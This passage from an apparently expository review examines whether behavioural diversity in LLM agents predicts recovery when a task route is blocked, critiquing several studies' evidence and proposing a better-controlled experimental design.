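A measure of spread is more useful if it predicts an outcome evaluators care about, such as whether an agent still finishes its task when its usual route is blocked. Some studies look for this link by comparing runs or agents without altering them. Others change how varied an agent is and check whether it does better, which is stronger evidence if nothing else changes.

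### Comparing runs and agents as they are

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave OpenAI models a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. The agent had to free one target part in a limited number of steps. Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. In simulated trials with GPT-4o, success rates were lower where more trials contained loops (r = −0.69).

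Part of this correlation probably comes from trial length. A trial ends when the agent frees the target, so successful trials tend to be shorter and leave less room for a sequence to repeat. For example, a trial that succeeds in five steps can't contain two non-overlapping sequences of three actions.

In part of the same experiment, the simulator sometimes gave the agent the opposite of an action's true result. With accurate results, the agent solved 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the results were false, it solved about 2.85 times as many, and loops were about 26% less common. False results contain no useful information about the puzzle, so they probably helped by interrupting the loops. Zenkri and Brock warn against interpreting the gain as better reasoning. The models are also out of date, but the result shows that an agent can become less repetitive and more successful without getting better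 at replanning.

In coding agents, more varied behaviour tends to go with failure. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 runs from 126 combinations of a language model and a framework (the paper's term for the harness, including its prompts and tools), comparing runs that solved their task with runs that didn't within each combination. The solved runs had lower transition entropy in 106 combinations, meaning that their short sequences of actions were less varied, and higher transition entropy in only 9. Solved runs also returned to earlier patterns of action less often in 113 combinations and more often in 3.

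Solved runs were probably both less varied and less repetitive because they were shorter, since a longer run has more room for new sequences and for repeats. Solved runs were shorter in 111 combinations and longer in 4. Ma and colleagues treat all these measures as signs of one property, the complexity of the trajectory. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) also found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones in three coding agents.

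Task difficulty alone can make trying more routes correlate with failure. Suppose an agent always moves to a new route after a failure. On 50 easy tasks, the first alternative works. On 50 hard tasks, the agent tries four alternatives and none of them works. Across the 100 runs, trying more routes correlates perfectly with failure, although the agent followed the same policy every time.

When we compare different agents, capability can create a misleading correlation in the other direction. For *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 trajectories of agents building machine-learning models for 75 Kaggle tasks. Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers recorded the type of model each draft proposed, such as decision trees or a convolutional neural network, and calculated the Shannon entropy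 of the types. Counting only these first drafts prevents long runs from inflating the entropy.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, but the results form two clusters. Agents using the three stronger language models (o3 and two versions of gpt-oss) proposed an average of 3.5 types in their first drafts, while those using the three weaker ones proposed 2.8. A stronger model may propose more methods and also write better code, so variety and medals could rise together even if variety didn't help.

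A correlation can also reverse when the harness changes. Ma and colleagues found that a lower error rate went with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. Getting out of the first series of errors within two turns, which sounds like good recovery, went with success in 44 and with failure in 54. They suggest that in some frameworks errors are a normal part of editing and testing, while in others they are a sign that the agent is stuck. They acknowledge that each combination solved a partly different set of tasks, so task difficulty could explain some of the reversals. Either way, an evaluator who finds that a diversity score predicts recovery with one harness should check that result with another.

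### Asking an agent for similar ideas

Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1 and two harnesses on 22 of the tasks. The normal prompts showed the agent its earlier drafts, asked for varied solutions, and asked for a simple first draft and more complex later ones. The altered prompts dropped both requests and instead asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts.

The altered prompts reduced variety. Agents proposed at most two types of model on 40% of tasks with the normal prompts and on 70% with the altered ones. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one harness and 8.4 with the other.

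About half of that fall came from two competitions on text normalisation, which means converting written text such as "10 kg" into the words a person would say. Agents with the altered prompts kept trying to use a language model called T5 and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods, and some of those worked. This is close to the situation of a blocked agent, since the agents had one method that they couldn't get to work and others that they could.

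However, the altered prompts asked for similar ideas, so an agent that stuck to T5 may have just been following instructions. So the experiment is better evidence that suppressing variety does harm than that adding variety helps. Removing the request for a simple first draft may also have left agents without an easy solution to fall back on. Audran-Reiss and colleagues accept that changing a prompt can have side effects like these.

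They also changed the temperature, which made no difference to the medal rate. This could mean that variety doesn't matter, or that the change in temperature affected the wording of the drafts more than their methods.

### Training an agent to keep several routes

The study by Ko and colleagues, whose procedure for collecting branches from saved states was described earlier, was mainly about a training method called Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO). They compare it with a standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output. DPO teaches the model to prefer success to failure but doesn't specify how to divide probability among several successful actions, so the model may settle on one of them.

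DDO sets such a target. It starts from a reference model that has already learned from successful runs. If that model gives successful action j the share r(j) of the probability it assigns to all the successful actions from a state, the target share is

q(j) = r(j)^α / Σ r(h)^α

where the sum is over the successful actions and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the shares stay as they are, and with α = 0, they all become equal. Ko and colleagues mostly use α = 0.5, which takes the square root of the odds. If the reference model prefers one action to another by 4 to 1, for example, the target is 2 to 1. Failed actions have no target share, and training just makes them less likely than successful ones.

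They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for three environments. In BabyAI, an agent moves around rooms and handles objects. BabaIsAI is a puzzle game in which the agent can change the rules, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table gives averages over the three. ESD is again the number of distinct successful routes per run, and H-ESD is its entropy version. I calculated the last column from the rounded averages.

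| Training | Success rate | H-ESD | ESD | ESD ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivProb (DPO with pairs chosen for diversity) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

DDO has the highest success rate and the highest ESD, but these results are linked because ESD can't exceed the success rate in a single set of runs. The last column roughly corrects for this by estimating the number of distinct routes per successful run. DPO lowered that number, while DDO kept it close to the reference model's. DDO therefore seems to have a higher ESD than the reference model mainly because it succeeds more often.

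The ratios are approximate because success and ESD came from partly different runs. On one BabyAI task, DPO's ESD was 0.77 and its success rate was 0.72, which would be impossible in a single set of runs. The route classes are also narrow. In BabyAI, two runs follow the same route only if their actions match after removing turns that cancel out, so two paths across a room to the same box can count as two routes.

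### Replacing one action

Ko and colleagues then ran the recovery test on BabyAI, replacing one action in the middle of each successful run with a different valid one.

| Training | Ordinary success rate, BabyAI | ESD, BabyAI | Recovery after the replaced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.92 | 0.52 | 75.2% |
| DivFreq (another diversity version of DPO) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 70.1% |
| DPO | 0.84 | 0.43 | 69.7% |

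The agent with the widest spread recovered most often, but the differences are small for the number of runs. Ko and colleagues ran each method at most 120 times, with up to 30 runs on each of four tasks. At that sample size, the margin of error on the 5.5-point gap between DDO and DPO is about 11 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The three methods also rank in the same order on all three measures, so the test can't separate the effect of spread from the effect of skill. Using only successful runs helps a little, since every agent had solved the task before the change. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes in general will probably also cope better with a mistake someone else introduces.

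Replacing one of an agent's actions leaves its original route open. If the experimenter makes the agent turn left instead of right, it can turn back and continue on that route. An agent that knows only one route could therefore recover from many such changes, but it would have no alternative if a door on that route were locked.

Two of Ko and colleagues' existing agents would make a better comparison. On BabyAI, DDO with α = 1 had a success rate of 0.90 and an ESD of 0.42, while DDO with α = 0.5 had a success rate of 0.92 and an ESD of 0.52. Because the agents are almost equally successful but differ clearly in spread, a difference in recovery would be harder to attribute to skill.

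The DPO model at two temperatures would make another useful pair. Raising its temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased its average ESD from 0.31 to 0.39 but barely changed its success rate (0.68 to 0.67). If recovery improved as much as it did between the two DDO agents, random sampling would be enough to produce the benefit.

### Closing a location

Fu and colleagues, who trained agents on simulated household tasks, came closer to testing a real block. Their method, TJPO, samples eight runs of each task and records how often the agent went to each location. It then gives each run a bonus based on the average distance between its visit counts and those of the other seven. The underlying training algorithm, GiGPO, only compares runs within a group, so an equal bonus for all eight would cancel out.

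In one of their examples, the task is to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The agent trained with GiGPO alone took the same route in seven of eight runs, checking the countertop and then getting the bottle from the dresser. In the eighth, it got a bottle from the toilet. The TJPO agent went straight to the toilet in three runs, checked the countertop and then the toilet in four, and used the dresser in one. Both agents succeeded every time. If each sequence of locations counts as a route, the order-1 effective number of routes is 1.46 for GiGPO and 2.65 for TJPO.

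The difference disappears if we define a route by the resources it depends on. GiGPO got the bottle from the dresser seven times and the toilet once, while TJPO got it from the toilet seven times and the dresser once. Both have an effective number of 1.46, and each would lose its usual source if one location closed. TJPO does use a wider range of sources in another example, where the agent has to clean a ladle. GiGPO took the ladle from the dining table in all eight runs, while TJPO took a different ladle from a countertop in two.

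To see whether this training helps when a route closes, Fu and colleagues chose 15 tasks in which the agent could get a suitable object from either of two kinds of location. They checked that each kind of location worked when the other was closed, then tested both agents with each closed in turn, for 240 runs per agent.

| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing closed | 99.2% | 97.5% |
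| One source closed without warning | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Instruction to avoid one source | 77.1% | 85.4% |

TJPO did better when a source was closed but slightly worse when nothing was closed, so greater skill at the ordinary task can't explain the gain. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the replaced actions.

The score for closed sources includes runs in which the agent never went near the closed location. Closing each source in turn largely keeps this from favouring a varied agent, which is less likely to depend on any one source. Suppose an agent uses the dresser in 90% of its runs and the toilet in the rest. It encounters the closed source in 90% of runs when the dresser is closed and 10% when the toilet is closed, which averages 50%. An agent that used each source half the time would also average 50%.

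If every run relies on just one source, and runs that miss the closure succeed at the usual rate, these scores work out to GiGPO recovering in about 57% of the runs that met the closure and TJPO in about 73%. The true rates could be counted from the logs, and could differ from these estimates if the agents often search both places.

The result is still based on one training run per method. The 7.5-point gap is 18 successes in 240 runs on only 15 tasks, so a few tasks could account for most of it. Moving on was also easier in this environment than it was for Agent X, because the closed locations disappeared from the list of available actions after the first refusal, while X could keep querying the offline database.

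### Designing a sound test

A better test would measure spread before anything fails and recovery afterwards, in separate runs that start from the same saved state. Using separate runs prevents early successes from cutting short the measurement of spread.

In the example of the company that needs a sales total, the experimenter could save the state just before the first database query. The experimenter then restarts each agent 20 times from that point with nothing broken, records the first route it takes in each run, and calculates its effective number of routes. All the agents use the same harness and prompt.

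In a second set of runs from the same state, the experimenter blocks whichever route the agent takes first and leaves only one of the other four open, chosen at random. Every agent gets the same list of random draws, and if a draw lands on the route the agent has already chosen, the experimenter draws again. This prevents the agent from succeeding just because its favourite route stayed open. The agent recovers if it sends the correct total by the open route.

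The number of attempts allowed after the block has to be small, because with four attempts any agent that never returned to a failed route would find the open one. With two attempts, an agent that picked at random from all five routes would find it in 1 − (4/5)² = 36% of runs, and one that picked at random but never returned to a failed route would find it in 50%. The experimenter can compare an agent's success rate with these baselines to judge whether its choices are better than chance.

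Skill needs its own measurement. The experimenter can tell each agent to use a particular route and see whether it succeeds, which separates an agent that never thinks of the dashboard from one that tries it and can't read the page. The analysis can then estimate

log(P / (1 − P)) = s + b · D + c · K

where P is the agent's probability of recovering, s is a constant for each saved state, D is its spread before the block, and K is its success rate when told which route to use. The constants absorb differences in difficulty between tasks. If b is positive, agents with a wider spread recover more often than equally skilled agents facing the same block.

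The test needs many agents, because 1,000 runs of two agents provide only one comparison between a wide spread and a narrow one. With ten agents, even a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Noise in the measure of spread makes this harder, because a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42 if half the variation in measured spread is noise.

A weak result wouldn't necessarily mean the agents replan badly. An agent that always takes the best route when nothing is broken has an effective number of 1, but it may still find another route immediately after a failure. Spread after a failure, which the table for X and Y measures, might predict recovery better. To test this, the experimenter could measure spread by repeatedly blocking routes on one set of tasks, then measure recovery on different tasks.

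Even a clear correlation could come from some other difference between the agents. The last step is therefore to change the spread of a single model, for example by training two versions with different values of α, and repeat the test. Before the repeat, the experimenter should check that the two versions differ in the routes they take, not just in wording, and that they carry out an assigned route equally well.
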